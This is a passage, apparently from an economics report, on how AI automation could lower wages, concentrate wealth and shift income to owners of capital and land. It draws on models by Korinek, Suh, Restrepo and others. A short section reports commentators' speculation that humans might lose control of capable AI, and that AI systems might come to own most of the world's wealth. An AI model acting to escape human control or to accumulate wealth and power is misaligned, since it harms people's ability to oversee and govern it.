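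Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It raises productivity, because plentiful capital takes over work that scarce labour used to do, and this raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Wages rise at first, while the productivity effect is larger, and fall once the crowding effect exceeds it.

In one example, an economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent. By the time machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, there are more workers than are needed for the tasks that still require people. Some of them have to take work that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

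Investment can postpone or reverse the fall, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
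| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large fraction quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI timetables come from a May 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. With the paper's starting values, a collapse leaves wages at a little over a third of their original level. In the AGI scenarios, wages stay at that level while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year.

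With the same values, and when some tasks always remain for people, wage growth depends on the speed of automation. If machines take over less than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation means faster wage growth in the long run. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh chose the values for illustration, so these percentages aren't safe limits. The order of the three cases is more reliable because it follows from the structure of the model.

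The model makes it easier for capital to catch up by assuming a single representative household that earns all the wages and owns all the capital, so a fall in wages never leaves savers poor while somebody else gets rich. In a real economy, how quickly capital catches up depends on what the new owners do with their income. They might save most of it, which would help wages recover, or spend it on land.

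Automation would also affect workers unequally. When Korinek and Suh let workers' skills vary in their model, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more while automation sharply devalues the labour of the majority. Average wages could then stay high long after most people's pay had started to fall.

### Work that AI could do but doesn't

A society can also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

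*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less comforting conclusion about the jobs that remain. The economist Pascual Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that computers can eventually do any work if they have enough computing capacity, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work would hold back growth if its quantity stayed fixed, and his examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, design and customer support, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

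The economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, because output would otherwise be limited to what a fixed number of people could produce. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If people kept the tasks they were least bad at, output from those tasks would stay fixed while the supply of everything else grew, and it would soon be worth using some compute for them.

Wages then depend on what it costs to replace a person with a computer. If a computer needs 15 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could earn £2 elsewhere, no employer will pay the accountant more than £30 an hour. Competition between employers also keeps the wage from falling much below £30, because hiring her frees compute worth that much. If engineers find a way to do the same work with 5 units, her wage falls to £10. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed to do a person's work eventually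 stops falling, and workers' wages depend heavily on the level at which it stops.

People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, which is why firms still employ them. Fortune (2026) presented the paper as an argument that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo says more cautiously that much of today's work "may never be automated".

Wages in this model stop keeping pace with economic growth, so the labour share goes to zero as compute accumulates. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, and that the total might one day reach 10^54. On these figures, today's computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The total would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, so if machines needed as much computation as brains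 do, the end of the process would be a long way off. Better algorithms would bring it closer by reducing the compute needed to replace each worker, but that would also lower wages.

Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they were before AGI, while Korinek and Suh find that they collapse. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), points out that going from no automation to complete automation can benefit workers even if going there from today's partial automation does not. In Korinek and Suh's model, with a given stock of capital, wages are the same at zero automation as at full automation, and higher in between. Two centuries of machinery have already raised workers' pay, and they could lose some of that gain.

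Wages also depend on which tasks machines take over first. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when automation mostly took over the expert parts of a job. For example, a translator who only checks a machine's output competes with many people who could not have translated the text themselves.

### Would people pay for a human?

For some work, customers partly want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, arguing that a race between machines, however fast, doesn't replace one between people. Restrepo anticipates this objection and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a superhuman one that never tired and was available at any hour. Many people probably wouldn't, but this reply doesn't apply to sport, where the audience cares about human struggle and achievement.

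Workers could receive most income even if human services add little to people's satisfaction. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes consumers who can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and only 1 more from human services. These consumers could live very well without any human labour, yet labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent as capital accumulates and the amount of labour stays fixed.

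This happens because people get their fill of everything the machines make, as with the carrots in Trammell and Patel's example. In the numerical example, an extra unit of capital is worth 10*e*^(−*K*) when there are *K* units, where *e* is about 2.72. Total spending on capital is proportional to *K* times that amount. That product falls from 3.7 when *K* is 1 to 0.34 when *K* is 5 and less than 0.005 when *K* is 10. The value of an extra hour of human services stays the same, so nearly all spending eventually goes to people.

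The example depends on people losing interest in additional machine-made goods. So far, inventors have kept finding new goods, and somebody who has enough clothes may still want a longer life or a private spacecraft. But Thompson and colleagues note ample evidence that consumers shift their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. This is a problem for Ray and Mookherjee's condition that spending patterns settle down, and for Restrepo's assumption that consumption grows in proportion.

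Whether the shift helps workers depends on whether people insist on humans in those sectors. Some nursing and teaching may stay human because people prefer it, while the related paperwork is automated. Government policy will also have a large influence because, as Korinek and Stiglitz observe, the value of public services such as education and health depends on social decisions as well as on markets. If rich people's taste for human company supported the labour share, workers would depend on the owners as customers rather than being essential to production.

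### Rising is not the same as reaching 100 per cent

Trammell and Patel's argument about inherited wealth assumes that nearly all income eventually goes to capital. Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but thinks that a share of 100 per cent needs much stronger assumptions. In his account, capital's share could reach 100 per cent only if capital and labour are perfect substitutes, or if capital grows without limit and its income far exceeds wages.

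In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, machines are perfect substitutes for people, but the wage is still 0.60 after capital has caught up, because machines cost something too. This contradicts Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution makes labour worthless. Workers' share of income goes to zero only because owners keep adding machines, so both of Albrecht's routes depend on accumulation that never stops.

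This makes his second argument the more important one. Investors keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation plus compensation for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If land, energy or anything else reduces returns enough, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 60 or 70 per cent. Fast progress in AI can also limit accumulation, because each new generation of equipment makes the last one obsolete and so raises the return investors need. A machine that loses 10 per cent of its value each year has to earn about 14 per cent to attract a patient investor, while one that loses 40 per cent has to earn about 44 per cent.

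Korinek and Suh's illustrative values suggest how much obsolescence might slow the accumulation of capital. They assume that capital loses 10 per cent of its value a year, and a fully automated economy then grows at 18 per cent a year. If capital lost 30 per cent, closer to the rate for chips that last only a few years, growth would be 8 per cent. Growth would stop at about 46 per cent. In this model, obsolescence at today's rates would therefore slow accumulation but not end it. The land and energy constraint is harder to dismiss, although it sends income to landowners and doesn't necessarily protect wages.

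Albrecht is right that economists should pay more attention to the long period in which labour still matters. But the catastrophe scenario doesn't require labour's share of income to fall to zero. If it fell from 60 per cent to 30, the average worker's pay would halve if output stayed the same, and would be unchanged if output doubled, as in the third row of the first table. Workers' pay therefore depends as much on the growth of output as on how it is divided. In either case, a capital share of 70 per cent would already make ownership a more important source of income than work.

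Korinek and Stiglitz describe another possible limit on the decline in the labour share. Older theories of innovation predict that as this share falls, inventors will put less effort into saving labour and more into saving capital, because capital then makes up more of the costs. But Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the remaining wages may be large enough to make replacing workers entirely worthwhile.

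AI may also spread more slowly than its abilities would allow. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, for many tasks computer vision could already perform, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They add that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware.

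Small differences in how fast the cost of AI falls have large effects on when it matches the cost of human labour. If AI costs a thousand times as much as a person for some task, the costs become equal in about ten years if AI's cost halves each year, and in three if it falls tenfold each year. The IEA's figures for energy per AI task match the faster rate, but energy is only part of the expense. Firms also have to reorganise their work around an AI system, which may cost far more than running it.

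### What national income can reveal so far

If AI were already moving income from workers to owners on a large scale, the labour share should be falling. *AI and Labor's Share of Income*, a commentary published in July 2026 by the economic data firm Haver Analytics, calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. It starts from the textbook case in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1. In that case, firms respond to cheaper capital by using proportionately more of it, so the labour share stays constant. A lasting decline could then mean that replacing workers has become easier.

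A falling labour share is an uncertain sign that AI is moving income from workers to owners. Korinek and Stiglitz attribute part of the growth in inequality to rents, including those of firms whose patents or networks keep out competitors, and they argue that globalisation has weakened workers' bargaining power. Either could lower the labour share without AI. The share is also hard to measure. A self-employed plumber's income, for example, is partly pay for his work and partly a return on his van and tools, and statisticians have to decide how to divide it. Two official series can therefore give quite different levels for the same year, so a lower figure in one series than in the other is not evidence of a fall.

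Automation can also advance without a large fall in the labour share. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over more tasks every year, yet the labour share declines only a little and wages keep rising. At a faster pace, in the range where capital limits wage growth, the labour share tends towards 100 per cent because the remaining human tasks become the scarcest input. Workers could be doing well in either case.

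AI companies' revenue gives a rough limit on how much of any recent change in the labour share AI could explain. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year, while American output is more than $30 trillion. If every dollar of that revenue came from American firms that had replaced a dollar of wages, and the displaced workers found no other jobs, the labour share would be about a third of a percentage point lower. If firms saved three dollars in wages for each dollar they spent on AI, it would be about one point lower. Other companies also sell AI, which raises the estimate, but many customers are abroad or use AI to help employees they have kept, which lowers it. AI could not yet explain most of a fall of several points unless firms saved much more in wages than they spent on AI.

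Job losses could appear before the national labour share changes much. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a form of technological unemployment that lasts only as long as the transition, while machines eliminate jobs faster than people can find new ones. Workers may have to learn a new trade or move house, and those who have just lost their income are often the least able to pay for either.

They suggest that the Great Depression was partly a crisis of this kind. Better farming methods reduced the need for farmers, so farm incomes fell. Many rural families couldn't afford to move or retrain, and because they bought fewer goods from the cities, city workers lost jobs as well. In their account, the crisis ended when the Second World War led the government to move people into factories and train them. Other explanations of the Depression give more weight to bank failures and monetary policy, but the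 example shows how a technology that makes a country richer in the long run can impoverish much of it for a decade.

AI would have to become a far larger business before it could have a similar effect through wages. Marciniak thinks the industry needs $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032. That would be roughly a tenth of American output by then, although the revenue would come from customers worldwide. Some of it could pay for things nobody produces today. The more of it that replaces existing wages, the more income will pass from employees to the owners of the machines.

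## How ownership of the gains becomes concentrated

Ownership of capital in the United States is far from equal. If every household owned an equal share, a shift of income from wages to profits would do little harm, because an average family would get back in dividends what it lost in pay. In July 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, put the richest tenth's share of household wealth at 59 per cent and the bottom half's at less than 3 per cent in his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026). In a speech that November, according to the news agency ANI, he put the same shares at nearly three-quarters and 2 per cent. Barr had switched between Fed datasets on wealth, so the difference doesn't mean that the richest tenth's share rose by 15 points in four months.

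Barr also said in November that labour's share of US national income had fallen to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. It had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*. It fell especially steeply over the past year. Barr conceded that measurement problems explain part of the fall but sees a clear downward trend even after adjusting for them. AI can't have started a decline that began in 2001, and AI companies' revenue is still too small to account for much of it. Like Korinek and Stiglitz, Barr blames market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power.

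As a rough example of what a further fall in the labour share would do, suppose the bottom half of households earns 20 per cent of all wages and, in line with its share of wealth, 2 per cent of all capital income. Its share of total income before taxes and benefits would then vary with the labour share as follows.

| Labour share | Bottom half's share of all income | Growth in output needed to keep its income the same |
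|---|---|---|
| 52.8% (mid-2026) | 11.5% | none |
| 30% | 7.4% | 55% |
| 0% | 2% | 475% |

### Houses and shares

Trammell and Patel similarly argue that if everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the figure for wealth, as the capital share approached 100 per cent. In a country where some people share all the income equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini is 0.75 if a quarter of the population shares the income, and 0.9 if only a tenth does.

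Rich and poor Americans own very different assets. About a quarter of the population has no wealth or owes more than it owns. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer 50 per cent. Ownership of shares in public companies has a Gini coefficient well over 0.9, and 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022.

Trammell and Patel predict that automation will raise the value of shares much more than the value of houses. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper machines earns more for its shareholders, but a bungalow in Kansas City doesn't help anyone build robots or generate power. Its value comes from the building, which slowly wears out, and from being near other people and their jobs. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. They add that the land under a typical house is worth little in itself, since the price of the median American house would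 buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Land could eventually become far more valuable if solar panels and robot factories cover much of the world. This would help a family with a farm more than one with a small garden. A family that owns only its home can't easily spend the gain, because it would have to pay the new, higher price to live anywhere similar. Owning the home would still protect the family from rising rents, a protection tenants couldn't count on.

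### How the gap would compound

Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, the income Gini would level off at a very high value, such as 0.95, if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided financial disasters, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. But the rich have historically saved more than the poor and earned higher returns, and if that continued, inequality would keep growing.

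A family that lives entirely on its investments increases its wealth each year by its saving rate *s* times its return *r*. After *t* years, the ratio of a rich family's wealth to an ordinary family's has grown by a factor of

((1 + *s*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 + *s*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>))^*t*,

where 1 stands for the rich family and 2 for the ordinary one. If the rich family saves 90 per cent of its income, the ordinary family saves 60 per cent and both earn 5 per cent a year, the ratio doubles in about 48 years. If the rich family earns 7 per cent, it doubles in 22. If both earn 20 per cent, which is conceivable in an economy growing as fast as Korinek and Suh's automated one, it doubles in 13 years even though neither family has access to better investments.

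Today, wages slow the concentration of wealth. People with no savings can start to save from their pay, and when the rich invest more, wages rise and returns on investment fall. Full automation would remove both effects.

Part of the evidence that large fortunes earn higher returns is Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the American universities with the largest endowments earned the most on their investments. He attributes this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Some of the extra return may have been a reward for risks that smaller funds couldn't take, but rich families could take those risks too.

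Many of the investments that small savers can't buy are in private companies, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel link this rise to the growing importance of intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explains its technology to the public also reveals some of it to competitors. Large investors can send experts to inspect it in private, so they are willing to pay more than the public would. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue because AI firms depend heavily on such secrets. They also point out that if a few people eventually owned nearly everything, companies would gain little by listing their shares for everyone else to buy.

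The rise from 8 to 19 per cent may not continue. AI might make it cheap to value a secretive company or to pool the savings of thousands of small investors. OpenAI and Anthropic may also list their shares, which would let ordinary savers buy in, though only after early investors had profited.

Private companies currently help break up old fortunes. When a start-up takes customers from an established firm, its founders and first employees get rich at the expense of people who inherited shares in the older company. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once machines do the work of entrepreneurs, because the machines' owners would also collect the founders' share.

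Over very long periods, how people invest would matter as much as how much they save. For example, suppose a bet doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it 40 per cent of the time. Someone who stakes everything each time soon goes bankrupt, and someone who never bets gains nothing. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth, the right stake is 20 per cent of one's wealth each round. Wealth then typically grows by about 2 per cent a round, reaching roughly 7.5 times its original level after 100 rounds. Trammell and Patel argue that, under simplified conditions, if everyone has the same saving rate and investment choices, people who invest in roughly this way almost certainly end up with nearly everything. The result doesn't specify how long this takes, so it describes the distant future better than the next few decades.

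### Poor countries and the young

Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. They write that for about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries had many workers without good equipment, and those workers produced much more once they got it. A clothing company can therefore profit by moving its sewing machines to a country with low wages. If robots did the sewing, low wages would no longer be a reason to move.

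Without this advantage, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. A country with a tenth of a rich country's income can catch up in about 80 years if it grows three percentage points faster, but never if both grow at the same rate.

Natural resources could help some countries. American companies, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their gains would be limited for a long time. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

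Full automation is a demanding condition, and catch-up growth can continue as long as firms still want more workers. But that growth could weaken before full automation in countries that earn much of their export income from call centres, bookkeeping or other office work that AI can do early.

Young people would have a similar problem. Most people now save from their wages while they work and spend the savings in retirement. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had, how many children they divided it between and how much they were willing to give away. A family that squandered its fortune could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to respond by putting more of their wealth into trusts that limit how quickly their descendants can spend it. American charitable foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year,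 but if returns were 20 per cent, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by roughly 15 per cent a year.

### Which companies keep the money

Trammell and Patel don't predict which firms will gain most. A company can keep a large profit only if its customers can't easily switch suppliers, and the difficulty of switching varies widely along the chain from chips to finished services.

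Most of the money spent on building a data centre goes to chip makers and other hardware suppliers. Developers want Nvidia's chips most, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei chips, which means adapting software it had built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Most customers would rather avoid that work, so Nvidia can charge more than the hardware alone would justify.

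Cloud companies own the data centres and rent out computing power. The five large companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's figures plan to invest the equivalent of about 2.5 per cent of American output in 2026. Very few other firms could spend that much. But high spending does not guarantee high profits, and shareholders will bear the loss if there are too few customers.

The position of model developers is more disputed. Many investors worry about them, according to *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), a report by the investment research firm Morningstar. Rival models are becoming more alike, the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply since 2023, and customers who reach models through another company's platform can switch with almost no effort. Morningstar still expects the leading developers to earn lasting profits. Anthropic made an operating profit in the first two quarters of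 2026. More users give a developer more data for improving its models, and large developers get discounts on computing power and can design their own chips. Morningstar adds that these advantages are not yet fully formed, and that widespread use of free models could undo them.

Consumers have kept a good deal of the benefit so far. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) use card payments by 174 million people to estimate that about 2.9 per cent of American consumers paid for at least one major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. Only 20 to 45 per cent of a provider's customers were still paying after a year, and more people switched when a competitor released a major new model. Using a supply and demand model based on these data, Egan and colleagues conclude that competition will hold prices down and leave consumers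 with a large share of the benefit, unless the services start to differ much more in quality.

That study covers only a small part of the market. If 2.9 per cent of all American adults paid $30 a month, the total would be less than $3 billion a year, a small fraction of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of that revenue must come from businesses and from customers abroad. A company that has rebuilt its accounts department around one provider's system will find it harder to switch than someone with a $20 subscription.

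Households may soon face a similar obstacle. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, agrees that models are becoming interchangeable but argues that personal agents will not be. An agent that books travel, sends email and has access to its user's bank account learns a lot about that person, and a new agent would have to learn it all again. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He is warning about what could happen, and the market is still fiercely competitive.

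*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates the question of whether models become interchangeable from the question of whether they are very expensive to build, which people often treat as one. Combining the answers gives four possible markets.

| | Cheap to enter | Expensive to enter |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": many firms sell similar models, as with medicines after their patents expire | "Brent Crude AI": the product is a commodity like oil, but only giant companies can produce it |
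| **Models differ** | "Specialized Frontiers": different firms lead in different niches | "Big AI": each generation needs more money and data, and the largest technology companies dominate |

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the market for AI that handles everyday tasks most resembles the oil market. Customers switch easily and prices fall, while a handful of companies pay for the data centres. Competition would limit the profit on each unit sold, but a few companies could still own most of the industry. The market for the most advanced models may be closer to "Big AI", depending on how far behind competitors are.

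### How much a lead is worth

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. This limits what other developers can charge, since their customers can rent computers and run a free model instead. Many of the best open-weight models come from China.

The non-profit Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models had narrowed their gap with the leading closed American models to just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The trend may have reversed by November, when Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because the United States had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American developers had made it harder to train new models on their models' output.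 The leading public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index that combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A recent change in the index's method accounts for a small part of that difference.

How much such a delay is worth depends on the speed of progress. If the value of the work a model can do doubles every year, a competitor six months behind offers about 71 per cent as much as the leader. If it doubles every four months, the same competitor offers about 35 per cent, and one nine months behind offers about 21 per cent. Faster progress can therefore make a lead more profitable even when competitors are no further behind in time.

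In his July speech, Barr drew on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra to explain why leading AI companies might also stay ahead for longer. AI requires a lot of data and computing power, which favours large firms. Developers also use AI to improve AI, so the company with the best model may have the best tool for building the next one. Barr said the resulting advantage could be greater than that of any earlier technology leader.

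So far, however, the leaders keep changing. *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026) reports that prices are plunging, that new competitors keep overtaking the market leaders and that start-ups are earning most of the new revenue from AI applications. The CCIA is a technology industry association and has an interest in persuading governments that its members face plenty of competition, but the first two claims agree with the card data and with Morningstar's account. Neither claim shows that ownership is widespread, because the lead can pass among a few firms.

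Many tasks don't require the best model. A shop owner who wants help with stock orders and customer emails may be content with a model as capable as last year's best, at a fraction of the price. A company with the best model earns large profits from its lead only on work where being slightly better is worth a lot, such as scientific research, finance or AI development.

Barr made similar points at Yale on 12 November. According to ANI, he said that "vigorous competition among the AI firms" had so far kept access "fairly broad", and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. He also warned that if a few AI firms came to dominate, the wealth of their owners and managers would surge, while smaller businesses would lose ground to large ones that could afford the best systems. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) notes that he was urging people to prepare for these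 outcomes, not predicting them. Barr added that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far.

Small businesses and less skilled workers could gain a lot if access stays broad. In his July speech, Barr described an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. AI cut the average time by 40 per cent and improved quality by 18 per cent, and the people who had done worst on their own improved most. But in a Fed survey, 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 per cent of those with no more than a high school education.

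But competition between AI companies doesn't protect workers whose jobs AI can do, because cheaper AI also lowers their wages, as it did for the accountant in the earlier example. Customers may pay lower prices, but someone who spends ten times as much saves ten times as much, and the displaced worker has lost a salary. Barr acknowledged that competition alone would not reduce inequality. Competition can prevent a few AI companies from collecting monopoly profits, but the income that used to go to workers could still go to the owners of chips, land and other firms.

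### Pensions, property law and abundance

Ordinary people own more capital than lists of billionaires suggest, because pension funds and public investment funds hold shares for them. A teacher with a retirement account may own a little of Nvidia. But the 42 per cent of Americans with no shares get nothing this way, and people with small accounts get little. Trammell and Patel add that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in a private AI company such as xAI, but an American can't do so through a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account.

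Pension funds also depend on wages, because workers and employers pay into them out of what the workers earn. Someone who never finds a job never builds up a pension. A retiree promised a fixed monthly sum doesn't get more when the fund's shares double in value. A government can avoid both problems by owning shares on behalf of everyone and paying out the income, but few countries have public funds large enough to replace wages.

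Ben Thompson, a writer on the technology business quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, finds it implausible that AI could become so capable and yet remain under human control and subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. He thinks humans would more likely lose control of such an AI. If they kept control, he expects that ideas about property would change considerably as goods became abundant.

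Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions. He objects to assumptions they leave unstated, especially that humans would remain the main owners of capital and that the law would protect fortunes of any size. He argues that AI systems would get the best returns and eventually own everything if they could own property, and that it would be hard for them to do business if they couldn't.

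This objection changes who ends up with the wealth more than it changes how wealth becomes concentrated. An AI that owned property and had no living costs could save all its income. At a return of 20 per cent, its wealth relative to that of a family saving 60 per cent of its income would double every ten years. By Trammell and Patel's reasoning, a patient AI would be more likely than a patient billionaire to end up with most of the world's wealth.

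Thompson's doubt is most convincing for the distant future, when the heirs Trammell and Patel describe might own galaxies, and less convincing for the next decade or two. Capital's share could rise to 70 per cent under existing property laws, and the people who gained would have good reason to defend those laws. If the laws did change, they could just as easily favour whoever controlled the machines as everyone else.

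Some critics also ask why inequality would matter in such a rich world. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. The economist Tom Holden argues that only inequality in consumption matters, and someone who owns a galaxy can't consume most of it. Patel disagrees and finds such differences hard to justify however well everyone lives. Mowshowitz takes more seriously the worry that the very rich could turn their wealth into power over everyone else.

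Growth could make up for a lot of inequality. In the example at the start, the bottom half of households could lose all their wages and still have their present income once output is 5.75 times as large. An economy growing at 18 per cent a year would reach that size in under 11 years. But that result is an average for the bottom half, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth that could grow. Mowshowitz agrees that people with no wages, capital or help from others would starve however cheap goods became. He thinks a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy, if someone still had the power and the will to collect it.

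## How scarce land and energy could push wages below the cost of living

In the earlier table of people and machines, the wage recovered to 0.60 whenever owners built enough capital to match the new machine workers. This only works if owners can build everything production needs, and they cannot build more land. When Korinek and Stiglitz add a fixed factor such as land to their model, real wages fall and landowners absorb the gains. Firms can produce as much labour as they like, so growth stops for lack of land instead of lack of workers. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the "return of scarcity".

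People could also become worse off without a pay cut, because they need land to live on as well as to work with. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's examples, rich landowners take the best homes near the centre of a city. Workers earn as much as before but have to move further out and spend more time commuting.

### Wages measured in land

A short calculation shows how wages fall. Suppose output is

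*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *L* is the combined work of people and machines, *K* is capital, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. A share *a* of output *Y* goes to workers of both kinds, *b* to owners of capital and *c* to landowners. The wage is therefore *aY*/*L*, and the rent per hectare is *cY*/*W*.

Now suppose labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while the amount of land stays the same. Output grows by a factor of *n*^(*a*+*b*), or *n*^(1−*c*), and the rent rises by the same factor. Because there are *n* times as many workers, the wage changes by a factor of *n*^(−*c*). If landowners receive 10 per cent of income and labour and capital grow a hundredfold, the wage falls to about 0.63 of its old level and the rent rises about 63-fold. An hour's pay then rents a hundredth as much land as before.

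Better technology could bring the wage back to where it was. A 58 per cent rise in *A* would be enough, which takes about 23 years at 2 per cent a year. But it would also raise rents by 58 per cent, leaving them a hundred times as high as at the start. Dividing the wage *w* by the rent *q* gives

*w* / *q* = (*a* / *c*) × (*W* / *L*).

Because *A* cancels out, how much land a person can rent with their wage depends only on the amount of land per worker, counting machines as workers.

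Suppose a woman earns £30,000 a year, of which £1,500 ultimately pays for land, including the plot under her flat and the fields that grow her food. After the hundredfold growth and the improvement in technology, she still earns £30,000, but the same land costs £150,000. Land would have taken her whole wage by the time labour and capital had grown twentyfold. General progress can't help her because it raises her wage and her rent equally. She could manage if she needed much less land, for example if farmers could grow her food on a hundredth of the area. The same is true of energy if its supply is fixed.

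The exact numbers depend on the Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly 1, so landowners' share of income never changes. The table shows how the results would differ with other elasticities if labour and capital grew a hundredfold, technology stayed the same and landowners began with 10 per cent of income.

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Rent | Wage measured in land | Landowners' share of income |
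|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 times as high | 0.8% of old level | 84 times as high | 0.01% of old level | 92% |
| 1 | 63 times as high | 63% | 63 times as high | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 83 times as high | 91% | 9 times as high | 10% | 1% |

If firms can easily do without land, for instance by building upwards, the wage hardly falls. If they can't, almost all income goes to landowners, and output can never grow more than tenfold. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that inventors would then look for ways to use less land, and long-run growth would depend on how fast they found them. People have been good at this so far. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, even though the economy is many times larger than when most people farmed. But in all three rows of the table, the wage buys much less land than before.

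A fixed factor can also eventually make wages fall under slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages keep rising. When they add a fixed factor that receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. The fixed factor lowers the return on investment until nobody wants to add more capital, while automation continues.

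That simulation keeps the level of technology constant. In a separate version, machines also do research, and technology improves so fast that wages eventually soar along with everything else. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two in one model. They think AI will probably speed up invention, but that factors in fixed supply will eventually hold back both production and research.

### People and machines in a Malthusian race

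If each new machine worker lowers the wage, it also lowers what the machines earn for their owners. Owners will keep adding machines only if they earn more than they cost to run. The wage can therefore fall below a person's cost of living only if a machine costs less than that to run.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, builds a model around this comparison. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus had argued that a population grows until wages only just cover the cost of living. Korinek treats people and machines as two such populations. A person does an amount of work *P*<sub>h</sub> and needs upkeep *s*<sub>h</sub>, and a machine does *P*<sub>m</sub> and needs *s*<sub>m</sub>. Machines multiply until their earnings only just cover their upkeep, at which point the human wage is

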